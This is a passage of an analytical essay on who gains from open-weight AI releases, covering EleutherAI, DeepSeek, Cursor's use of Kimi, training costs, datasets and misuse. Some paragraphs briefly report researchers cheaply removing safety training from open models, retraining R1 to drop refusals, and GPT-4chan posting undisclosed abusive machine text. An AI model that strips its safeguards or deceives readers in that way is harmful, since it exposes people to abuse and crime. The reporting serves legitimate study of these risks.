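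Patel and Han also warned against dismissing work on model design. Much of it was meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and tests on small models cannot measure that benefit. They tested only public data, whereas the leading companies buy or produce much of theirs. According to Ho's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Such an advantage depends partly on money, because someone who learned exactly how a company made its data might still be unable to afford to do the same.

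### What published weights leave out

Nobody can tell from a model's weights which documents the developer removed, what mixture of data it used, or which experiments failed. Several developers in the table above, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba, published their models' weights and still had large advantages over small developers, so publishing weights evidently did not make everyone equally efficient. The table does not show how much of each advantage came from secret methods, since a method can be public without being widely used.

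A user can benefit from a training method without knowing what it is. If a developer finds a way to train a small model to perform as well as an old, large one, anyone who downloads the small model can get that performance more cheaply. People with little hardware benefit most directly. A competitor that wants to train its own model gets much less help unless the developer also explains the method.

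Such explanations have become rarer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data and training compute were among the least disclosed subjects. Developers of open models scored above average, but some also disclose very little. When the American company Thinking Machines Lab released its open model Inkling in 2026, the software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in its documentation of the training data. The documentation contained little more than a statement that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties.

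The argument that competitors gain little is easier to defend for a company that publishes only weights than for EleutherAI, which disclosed much more.

### The case that methods are now the valuable secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that developers had published everything until a couple of years earlier, so open models were fairly good and a company's results depended mostly on how much money it had raised. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing. He expected methods to improve compute efficiency about 3.2-fold a year, so a two-year lead would be equivalent to having 10 times as much compute, and a four-year lead 100 times. He thought a few American companies would pull far ahead of everyone else, including open models, if they could keep their secrets.

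Aschenbrenner considered weights much less important at that stage. He thought stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not do much for China, but that this would change once AI systems could do AI research themselves. EleutherAI also held that the weights of an existing model give a serious competitor little, but it thought the important knowledge was already public, while Aschenbrenner thought it was still inside the laboratories.

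Heads of AI companies have said similar things. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei warned of industrial espionage by China. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes him as saying "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". The figure is hard to check because he gave no example, and he was asking the government for help. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He now runs a company that has raised $3 billion, far less than the largest laboratories spend, so he has an interest in ideas mattering more than compute. But Ho also observed that models had kept improving over the previous year without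 much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the most likely reason.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of long leads has held up less well. DeepSeek followed o1 with R1 in four months, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret. A secret can be worth a lot of compute and still not last, either because others work it out or because it leaks. Leaks look likely because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some methods away. RAND considers methods far harder to contain than weights, since a company can guard weights in one place, while methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

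Undisclosed methods can also spread when researchers change jobs. Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to someone who knew an American company's secrets. Even a real offer that high would be ambiguous evidence of the secrets' value, because the laboratory would also be paying for the researcher's future work.

xAI took the matter to court. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had poached its employees and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports, she found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again, with a complaint that centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer. According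 to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Lin ruled in June that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about its Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. This time she did not allow xAI to amend its complaint.

The case shows that xAI thought its methods were worth suing over, but not that OpenAI obtained them or would have gained much from them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that, in the second ruling, Lin also held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A well-funded laboratory that wants to know how a competitor trains its models can therefore hire people who worked there and, within limits, ask them about their experience. A university group usually cannot compete for these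 people, so it depends much more on what developers publish.

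## What do well-funded laboratories gain from open releases?

Black and colleagues claim that leading laboratories would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B, a claim that is strongest for the weights. Well-funded companies may still gain from the methods and data released with a model, or from hosting it commercially, and a release may lead them to act sooner.

### Cheaper training and the size of the lead

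*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens when cheaper processors or improved methods make it possible to train a better model for the same money. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) distinguishes two effects of reducing the amount of training data a developer needs. Under the access effect, reaching any given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, anyone who spends as much as before, including the largest investors, gets a better model.

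Pilz and colleagues' model is conceptual, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose the level of a model is

L = log₁₀(E × I)

where I is the number of dollars spent on training and E is efficiency, which starts at 1. Ten times as much money, or ten times the efficiency, raises the level by one. Three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on each model.

| Efficiency | Cost of reaching level 9 | Large developer | Medium developer | Small developer |
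|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | $100 million | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | $10 million | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The access effect is the fall in the cost of reaching level 9, and the performance effect is the rise in the level each developer can reach. When efficiency reaches 1,000, the small developer can train a model that only the large developer could train when efficiency was 10. By then the large developer has moved up two levels, so its lead has not changed.

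In practice the lead can grow, because the largest investors keep raising their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training cost about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and up to $100 million for GPT-4. The lead can shrink if models reach a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from improving them further. If nothing above level 10 were useful, the medium developer in the example would catch up with the large one when efficiency reached 1,000. But in fields where people compete directly, such as financial trading, a very small lead may still be worth a lot.

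Publishing a method and publishing weights have different effects in this example. Suppose efficiency is 10 and someone releases the weights of a level-8 model. The small developer goes from level 7 to level 8, and the other two gain nothing. If someone instead publishes a method that triples efficiency, all three developers rise by log₁₀ 3, or about 0.48, and the gaps between them stay the same. The large developer saves the most money. Without the method, it would have had to spend $300 million instead of $100 million to get the same result, so it saves $200 million, while the small developer saves $2 million.

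This assumes that the method was new to everyone. If the large developer had already been using it in secret, publication would help only the other two and shrink the large developer's lead by about half a level. Pilz and colleagues thought that leading developers increasingly had such private advantages. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

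### The older view that openness favours hardware

Some people in the field had worried about openness for nearly the opposite reason to EleutherAI's. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was founded, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an essay that criticised their plan to share their work. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, although sharing its research would help it recruit in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk.

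The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers share their algorithms, an advantage in hardware matters more, which favours governments and companies that are already powerful. He also thought openness could make a race between developers closer, leaving the leader less time to spend on safety.

Sutskever and Bostrom were mainly concerned with the knowledge needed to build an advanced system, while EleutherAI was defending the release of weights for models that leading laboratories had already surpassed. In the example above, Sutskever and Bostrom were worried about a rise in efficiency, and EleutherAI was releasing a level-8 model when level-9 models already existed. Both positions can be right, as long as a release does not contain methods that the owners of the most hardware lack.

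Hardware also affects what people can do with finished weights. Pilz and colleagues note that a large investor can run more copies of a model, and run them faster. A company with 100,000 processors therefore gets far more work out of the same weights than a university group does. But the company gains from the release only if it would otherwise have used a worse model.

### Weights and the companies that are behind

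In July 2025, a stock analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg whether his thinking about open models had changed. He replied that some models were becoming too big for many other people to use, and that Meta therefore had to ask whether sharing them was helpful or "really just primarily helping competitors" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

He was thinking aloud and did not name a competitor that had gained. He also said that Meta's approach had not changed much, that the company had never released everything, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading models. But his point about size is sound. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, about 14 times the combined memory of the two graphics cards that could run GPT-NeoX-20B. Most university groups would have to rent servers to use such a model, while a competing company already has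 them.

Cursor, which sells a programming tool, is a well-documented example of a company that gained this way. Data Phoenix's *Cursor launches Composer 2* gives its valuation as $29.3 billion. Cursor depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* explains that this left Cursor little freedom to set its prices, so it needed its own model.

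In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. Users then noticed references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor continued training Kimi's weights on a large collection of code, then applied reinforcement learning in a simulation of the environment where the model would work. A customer with ordinary paid access to a closed model could not have done this.

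Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 44.2 for the company's previous model, 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company's own test may favour its product, but the three companies' models ranked in the same order on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Cursor did not design. Data Phoenix reports scores on that test of 61.7 for Composer 2, 58.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.1 for GPT-5.4. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens for Composer 2, a fifth of OpenAI's price for GPT-5.4 and a tenth of Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6.

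It is harder to estimate how much of this Cursor owed to the open release. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, though he had a reason to play down Kimi's contribution because users were pressing the company to explain itself. If his figure is right, Cursor's own training used three times as much compute as the base model had, and repeating Moonshot's work would have raised its compute bill by about a third. A company valued at $29.3 billion could probably have paid for that. Using the open weights also saved Cursor the time and expertise needed to train a large base model, and avoided the risk that a first attempt would fail.

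Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi base. It has since announced that it is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor closely resembles the second-rank company that gains from a release until it trains its own model. The gain was temporary, but it helped Cursor compete with Anthropic and OpenAI in the meantime.

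Even Meta, one of the richest developers, may have gained in a similar way. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba to help train its next model, code-named Avocado, through distillation. The report does not establish how much these models contributed. Open models are convenient for distillation because a developer can run them on its own hardware without limits, and because companies that sell closed models usually forbid customers to use the outputs to build a competing model.

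The premise that leading laboratories gain little from open weights is therefore true only of laboratories whose own models are better than the open ones, whatever their budgets. In 2022 the richest laboratories generally did have better models, so EleutherAI could treat having money and having a better model as nearly the same thing. Cursor was well funded but did not have a better model of its own.

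### EleutherAI's methods at Google and Meta

Leading laboratories used some of EleutherAI's methods. The clearest case is the parallel layer design that GPT-NeoX-20B shared with GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built in 2021.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network (MLP) then processes each token separately. In the standard design, the network has to wait for the result of attention. In GPT-J, both work on the same input at the same time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), about a large image model from Google that also uses this design, gives the formula as

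y = x + MLP(y′) + Attention(y′)

where x is the input to the layer, y′ is a rescaled copy of it, and y is the output.

The parallel design saves time mainly by reducing how often processors have to exchange results. Developers have to split a large model across many processors, which each compute part of a result and then exchange and add up the parts. The standard design typically needs two such exchanges per layer, and the parallel design needs one. The parallel design also lets programmers combine several small multiplications into larger ones, which processors handle more efficiently.

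Google used the parallel design in PaLM, its largest language model of 2022. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), by Pope, Douglas and colleagues, all of whom worked at Google, credits the design to Wang and Komatsuzaki. The PaLM team reported that it made training about 15% faster, a figure that also appears in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023). The design also made the finished model faster to run. When Pope and colleagues put the two parts back in sequence and generated text on 64 processors, each step took 14% longer.

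At the slower speed, PaLM's training run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have occupied Google's processors for 15% longer, and in that extra time the faster design could have performed

0.15 × 2.5 × 10²⁴ = 3.75 × 10²³ operations

That is more computing than GPT-3's training run used, and between six and seven times what EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, its largest model. If Google would not otherwise have used the parallel design, it saved that computing because of one idea from a volunteer project.

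Google might well have found the idea of parallel layers elsewhere. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) credits GPT-J with introducing them, but *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* also cites earlier work from 2019. The saving was also small compared with PaLM's total cost, and Google could have trained PaLM without it.

Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) paper also names EleutherAI's GPTNeo as the inspiration for using rotary embeddings, which tell the model where each token stands in the text by rotating the lists of numbers that attention compares. The paper credits the technique itself to Su and others, but a company like Meta could learn from EleutherAI that it worked well in large models. This resembles, on a much smaller scale, the feasibility knowledge that EleutherAI considered so important in the case of GPT-3.

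Google and Meta could have learned all of this without EleutherAI's weights.

### The Pile

Many of the same companies used EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. *Pythia* (2023), a paper about a later set of EleutherAI models, lists Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG, Meta's OPT and the Chinese model WuDao among the models whose developers had used it.

In training Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the world's largest technology companies, used EleutherAI's data at a larger scale than EleutherAI ever did. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), at least nine of the model's 15 training datasets came from EleutherAI's Pile, including collections of books, medical abstracts and questions about programming. The team also based its tests on EleutherAI's evaluation software. Megatron-Turing NLG appeared four months before EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B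 and took about 15 times as much compute to train.

Meta used less of the Pile. *OPT* (2022) lists a subset of it as one of five sources for OPT-175B, alongside three datasets from an earlier Meta model and a collection of Reddit posts.

Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* identified more users of the Pile, including Apple, Bloomberg and Databricks, from company papers and posts. Anthropic confirmed using the Pile for its assistant Claude. Salesforce said it had used the Pile to build a model for "academic and research purposes", but it released the model publicly in 2022, and people have downloaded it at least 86,000 times. The list is probably incomplete, because companies seldom disclose their training data.

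These companies saved only a modest amount of money. By Cottier's estimates, collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would cost only about 5% as much as the compute for its final training run, so a company that could afford the compute could also afford the text. A group without a budget would have struggled much more without the Pile, so EleutherAI could fairly expect the dataset to matter more to small developers than to large ones.

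The Pile also carried legal risks. It included Books3, a collection of more than 180,000 books, and subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. Many authors have sued AI companies over the use of their books, and EleutherAI's official download site no longer offers the Pile. EleutherAI also faced a lawsuit, which the plaintiffs withdrew. A well-funded company can pay lawyers or buy licences, but it is also a more attractive target for a claim.

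### DeepSeek's methods

Leading laboratories could learn more from DeepSeek than from EleutherAI, because DeepSeek's models were much closer to their own. In January 2025, two days after R1 caused technology shares to fall, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was still studying several new things DeepSeek had done and hoped to use some of its advances. Meta had far more hardware than DeepSeek and had already released several generations of its Llama models.

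Moonshot AI followed DeepSeek's design more directly. Its 2025 paper on Kimi K2 describes an architecture similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Both models are sparse, and both compress the information that attention stores about earlier tokens, which reduces the memory needed to run them. Cursor then built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek's published work therefore helped Moonshot build a strong open model, and Moonshot's weights helped Cursor, an American company, compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot could have controlled who benefited from its release.

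A laboratory that learns a more efficient method does not have to spend less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay he published soon after R1. He thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one would expect from the field's steady improvement in methods. He expected companies to put such savings into training better models because better models are worth so much, which is an example of the performance effect. Amodei was also arguing for stricter controls on selling advanced processors to China, and that case is stronger if hardware still matters after methods have spread.

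### How American laboratories responded to R1

Even a laboratory that learns nothing from an open model may have to respond to it. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The same day, Sam Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, including to users who did not pay. It had announced the model in December and said it would come out around the end of January, so the release was probably not a response to DeepSeek. In early February, OpenAI began to show users a fuller account of o3-mini's reasoning. Competition from DeepSeek's R1, which displayed all of its reasoning, probably prompted this change.

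The news about R1 would have put pressure on OpenAI even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private. DeepSeek also offered an app, which had become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and a paid service that was much cheaper than o1. Customers could compare both with OpenAI's products without downloading the weights. Investors were reacting mainly to reports of how little DeepSeek had spent on training, and DeepSeek could have published that figure without releasing the model.

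Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, Microsoft and Amazon were able to add the model to their cloud services within days, so American companies could use it without sending their data to China. Other hosting companies could also offer it and compete on price. DeepSeek could not later withdraw the model or raise its price for everyone, as the owner of a closed model can. A closed model at the same low price would have been a weaker and less lasting competitor.

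At the end of January, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models and needed a different strategy. In August 2025, the company released two models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Of the responses to R1, this is the one most clearly tied to its public weights, because OpenAI would have had little reason to give models away if DeepSeek had only sold access to R1. Still, Meta and Alibaba had been releasing strong open models for some time, so R1 was probably not the only cause.

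It is much less certain that R1 sped up capabilities research. Releasing a finished model a few weeks early changes when customers get it, but not necessarily when the laboratory finishes the next one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already competing closely before DeepSeek joined them. GPT-NeoX-20B, which was weaker than GPT-3, can hardly have put comparable pressure on anyone in 2022.

### What the releasing and hosting companies gain

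A company that releases a model may benefit from the release more than its competitors do. Meta earned $46.6 billion of its $47.5 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2025, so it lost few sales by giving away models that OpenAI would have sold. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. He hoped that outside developers would improve Llama and build tools for it, so that Meta would not have to depend on a competitor's closed system.

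Companies that rent out computers also gain, because most people who want to run a large open model need to rent hardware. CoreWeave had already seen this when it lent EleutherAI the processors for GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta did not rent out computers in 2025, when its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the company was not really thinking about offering its computing capacity to outside customers. People who ran Llama models in the cloud paid rent to other companies.

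The Composer 2 case also involved a hosting company, Fireworks AI. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot did not disclose the terms, but it gained at least a well-known customer for its model, and Fireworks AI gained a customer for its servers.

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that openness does little to reduce the power of the largest technology companies, even though open models can be useful and outsiders can inspect and adapt them. Their reason is that these companies still control most of the computing power, much of the data and the main software tools. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the two best-known tools for building AI models. When outsiders use such tools, their work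 fits easily into the company's own systems, and they learn skills that the company wants in new hires. They also warn that companies can use the good reputation of open-source software to argue against regulation.

The history of the Pile supports part of this. EleutherAI's volunteers built it to help people outside the large companies, but some of the richest companies in the world also used it for free. EleutherAI's own models depended on hardware from Google and CoreWeave.

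Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give a more favourable account in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that open weights let many people, not only the developer, decide how a model should behave. This is compatible with Widder and colleagues' point about computing power, because a hospital can adapt a model to suit its patients and still rent servers from Microsoft.

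The disagreement depends partly on what an open release is compared with. Open models leave a lot of power with cloud companies, compared with a world in which universities own large computers. But without open models, most users would pay a large company for closed access and depend on it for both the model and the hardware. A customer who rents servers to run an open model can move the same weights to a cheaper host.

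## What do those with less money gain, and what harm can follow?

A company like Cursor can easily pay for the servers to run a large open model. Black and colleagues expected their release to help mainly people who cannot spend that much. How much these people gain depends on what it costs to use a trained model, and on what they can do with its weights that they could not do as customers of a closed model. Low costs also help the few among them who want to do harm.

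### The cost of using a finished model

Cottier (2022), in *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, calculated the cost of running BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. A rented server with eight data-centre processors cost $10 an hour. Over a full day, it would cost $240 and could produce about 150 million English words. OpenAI would have charged about $4,000 for the same amount of text from GPT-3.

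BLOOM was cheaper only for heavy users, though. The server cost the same however little text it produced, while OpenAI charged by the amount. The costs were equal at

150 million × 240 / 4,000 = 9 million words a day

A student who needed a million words in total could buy them from OpenAI for about $27. The $10 hourly rate also applied only to customers who rented the server for at least three months, so the minimum cost was about $22,000.

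Cottier made rougher estimates for larger projects, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Project | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Text equal to 1% of all posts on Twitter, for a year | $160,000 (88,000 to 260,000) | $250,000 |
| A programming assistant for a million developers, for a year | $2 million (0.26 to 8.4 million) | $500,000 |
| Developing a copy of GPT-3 from scratch | $13 million (4 to 36 million) | Not included |

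The Twitter example represents a disinformation campaign. With BLOOM's weights, a year of computing for the campaign would cost about one-eightieth as much as developing such a model, and less than employing the campaign's staff. Generating the same text with GPT-3 would have cost $1.9 million, if OpenAI had allowed it.

Cottier first concluded that even the largest useful deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much as developing the model. In February 2023 he changed his mind and wrote that the most commercially successful models use far more compute in deployment than in development. Open weights therefore save a researcher or a small firm most of the total cost, but a company that wants to serve millions of people still needs a lot of money.

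### Who can run a leading open model

In his summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier wrote that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model by themselves. He thought a top computer science graduate would need about three months of effort to learn how. His more detailed estimate was 5,000 people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. He had lowered it after a non-engineer at an AI laboratory objected, and he later wondered whether running BLOOM, which he had not tried, was easier than he had assumed.

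Running an open model takes less skill now, because free programs can install and run many of them with a few commands. Memory is a bigger obstacle than skill, since the processors have to hold all the weights at once.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) | 20 billion | 2 | 40 GB | Two consumer graphics cards |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 2 | 352 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors |
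| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion | About 0.6 | About 14 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | At least 0.5 | At least 500 GB | A server with eight 80 GB processors, or larger |

People with one good graphics card have gained a great deal. They can run gpt-oss-20b, which is much better than GPT-3, on less hardware than GPT-NeoX-20B needed. But they still can't run the best open models, which need a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It would take at least 21 consumer cards with 24 GB each just to hold Kimi K2.5. Because Kimi K2.5 is sparse and uses only about 32 billion of its parameters at a time, it needs less computation for each token than BLOOM did, but the cards still have to store all of its parameters.

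Fine-tuning needs still more memory. A common way of adjusting every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program also stores information about how each weight is changing. For a trillion parameters this is 16,000 GB, enough to fill 200 processors with 80 GB each. Other methods use less memory by adjusting only a small set of added weights, but the original weights still have to fit in memory.

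A university group can study small and medium-sized open models on its own machines, but usually has to rent servers for the largest. People who can afford neither their own machines nor rented servers still depend on hosting companies.

### Research that needed the weights

Biderman told the Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used EleutherAI's first three language models. She also said that after the group released a set of models for mathematics, academics at more than a dozen universities wrote to say how it would help their research. These are her own figures, and the academics were only predicting benefits, but some of the published work is easy to identify.

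Three of the seven studies that Black and colleagues cited as benefits of earlier releases needed different kinds of access to public models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave EleutherAI's models passages from the Pile, their training data, and checked whether the models continued the passages word for word. GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the dataset, and larger models memorised more than smaller ones. This required the training data as well as the models. Kevin Meng and colleagues found where a model stores particular facts, and changed a few of its weights so that it gave a different answer. Nobody could do this through a paid service. Stephanie Lin and colleagues wrote questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and found that larger models tended to answer less truthfully. They needed only the models' output, and they tested GPT-3 through a paid service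 alongside the public models.

Black and colleagues also proposed several kinds of safety research for GPT-NeoX-20B. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its outputs, is the clearest case for releasing the weights. They hoped it would reveal deceptive or otherwise harmful processes inside a model before these caused a failure. Some of their other proposals, such as having a model write out its reasoning or help with alignment research, are possible with paid access. They acknowledged that work on automated research assistants might speed up capabilities research.

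EleutherAI later designed its Pythia models for this kind of study. The 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained them all on the same data in the same order and published many saved copies from each training run. Researchers can compare these copies to see when a model learned something and how that depends on the model's size. No Pythia model was ever near the frontier, so a model can be very useful for research without giving leading laboratories anything better than they have.

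Much of the research on how well safeguards work has also relied on open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports several cases, including one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute and another that did something similar to an open model with about a hundred examples. Developers can only fix this weakness if someone finds it, but malicious users can learn about it from the same papers.

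Some studies need more than a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers also need the training data to check whether it included the questions in a test.

### Companies, public bodies and smaller languages

In December 2025, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many models, published an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. By late that year, open models processed about a third of the tokens. More than half of the tokens they processed were for role-play, such as interactive fiction. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, put open models' share of use among large companies at 11% in 2025, down from 19% the year before.

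The figures fit the view that open models matter more to smaller users, since OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, while Menlo Ventures studied companies with money to spend. But neither source counts people who run a model on their own computers, though having the weights matters most to them.

Start-ups have used open weights to build products that compete with those of larger companies. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, apparently built its research tool on DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity is not poor, but it had not trained a comparable model of its own.

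A bank's technology company built Typhoon, a Thai language model, from the weights of a model by the French company Mistral. AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has built models for Southeast Asian languages on open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Both organisations had considerable resources, but the people who benefit are largely speakers of languages that American and Chinese developers give less attention to.

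*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also lists languages with little training text, developing regions and places without reliable internet access among the main beneficiaries of open models. Three of the contributors work for Z.AI, which releases large open models and so has an interest in emphasising these benefits.

### What weights add when closed access is cheap

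As of 2026, anyone can use a strong closed model for a few dollars per million tokens, so someone who only wants good answers to ordinary questions may gain only a lower price from an open release. The weights still matter to people whose needs a closed model doesn't meet.

A hospital or bank may not be allowed to send its records to another company. With an open model, its staff can fine-tune the model on those records while keeping them on their own machines. Defenders of computer networks can do the same with confidential information about an attack.

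Researchers may also need to use exactly the same model years later. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters can also prevent research. One team that wanted to simulate behaviour in online communities, including abuse, used an unfiltered model because most closed models would have suppressed abusive text.

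Users can also change how an open model behaves. DeepSeek's R1 avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity retrained it to discuss them and published the result as R1-1776. Many people would call this an improvement, but a developer who lets users remove political censorship from a model also makes it possible for them to remove its refusal to help with a crime.

Kapoor and colleagues note that open models have some disadvantages for innovation. Developers of open models usually do not see how people use them, so they cannot learn from that use as the operator of a paid service can. Each user also adapts the model differently, so improvements do not easily reach everyone.

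### Do a few actors do nearly all the damage?

In its 2021 post, EleutherAI predicted that the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably cause more than 99% of the damage from technologies like GPT-3. It gave no data for this and did not quite say that these actors were well funded, though it implied as much, since the surrounding argument was about how easily well-funded organisations could build such models. A year later, Black and colleagues wrote more explicitly that companies and governments able to pay for training were "overwhelmingly more likely" to do large-scale harm with a language model than a random individual.

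The claim is extreme even by the standards of very unequal distributions. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of such inequality, the worst fraction p of actors causes a share of the damage equal to

share = p^k

where a smaller k means that fewer actors do more of the harm. Under the familiar 80–20 rule, the worst 20% cause 80% of the damage, so k is about 0.139. The worst 1% then cause 0.01^0.139, or about 53%. For them to cause 99%, k would have to be about 0.002.

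Even if the figure were right, it would not show that a release is safe. The figure measures how unequally damage is distributed, but the argument depends on how many of the worst actors lack an equally good model. If ten groups are responsible for nearly all the damage and nine already have such a model, a release helps only one more, but if five lack one, it helps five. When damage is very unequal, giving a model to many more people also makes it more likely that they include one of the worst actors.

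The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. Some evidence supports EleutherAI's argument in the case of the most serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's researchers expected most catastrophic harm from AI in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers using it to do more of what they already do. Tse and colleagues also think well-resourced actors pose most of the risk of misusing the largest open models, because these models take so much compute to run and fine-tune. But the need for so much compute is a temporary barrier, since later models can do the same things on cheaper hardware.

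Other harms come from people with very little money. The clearest example is sexual images made of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found that the culprits are typically individuals or online groups, who target people they know as well as public figures. Many of the open image models they use can run on a laptop or a phone. These are not language models, but they show that cheap tools can let many people each do serious harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold for high risk is meaningful help to novices, which means the company is worried about people who could not have managed without the model.

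### GPT-4chan and WormGPT

EleutherAI's GPT-J became the basis of at least one notorious model and probably a second. The developers who built on it didn't have to remove any safety training because GPT-J had none.

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes videos about the field, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racist and abusive discussion. He had the resulting model, GPT-4chan, post tens of thousands of messages on the same board without telling readers that a machine wrote them. He also published the weights through Hugging Face, which soon blocked further downloads. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what he had done.

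Kilcher openly explained how he made GPT-4chan, so its origin is certain. A private person with modest resources could clearly turn an EleutherAI model into a source of abuse. The extra harm is hard to measure because people had already filled the board with similar posts.

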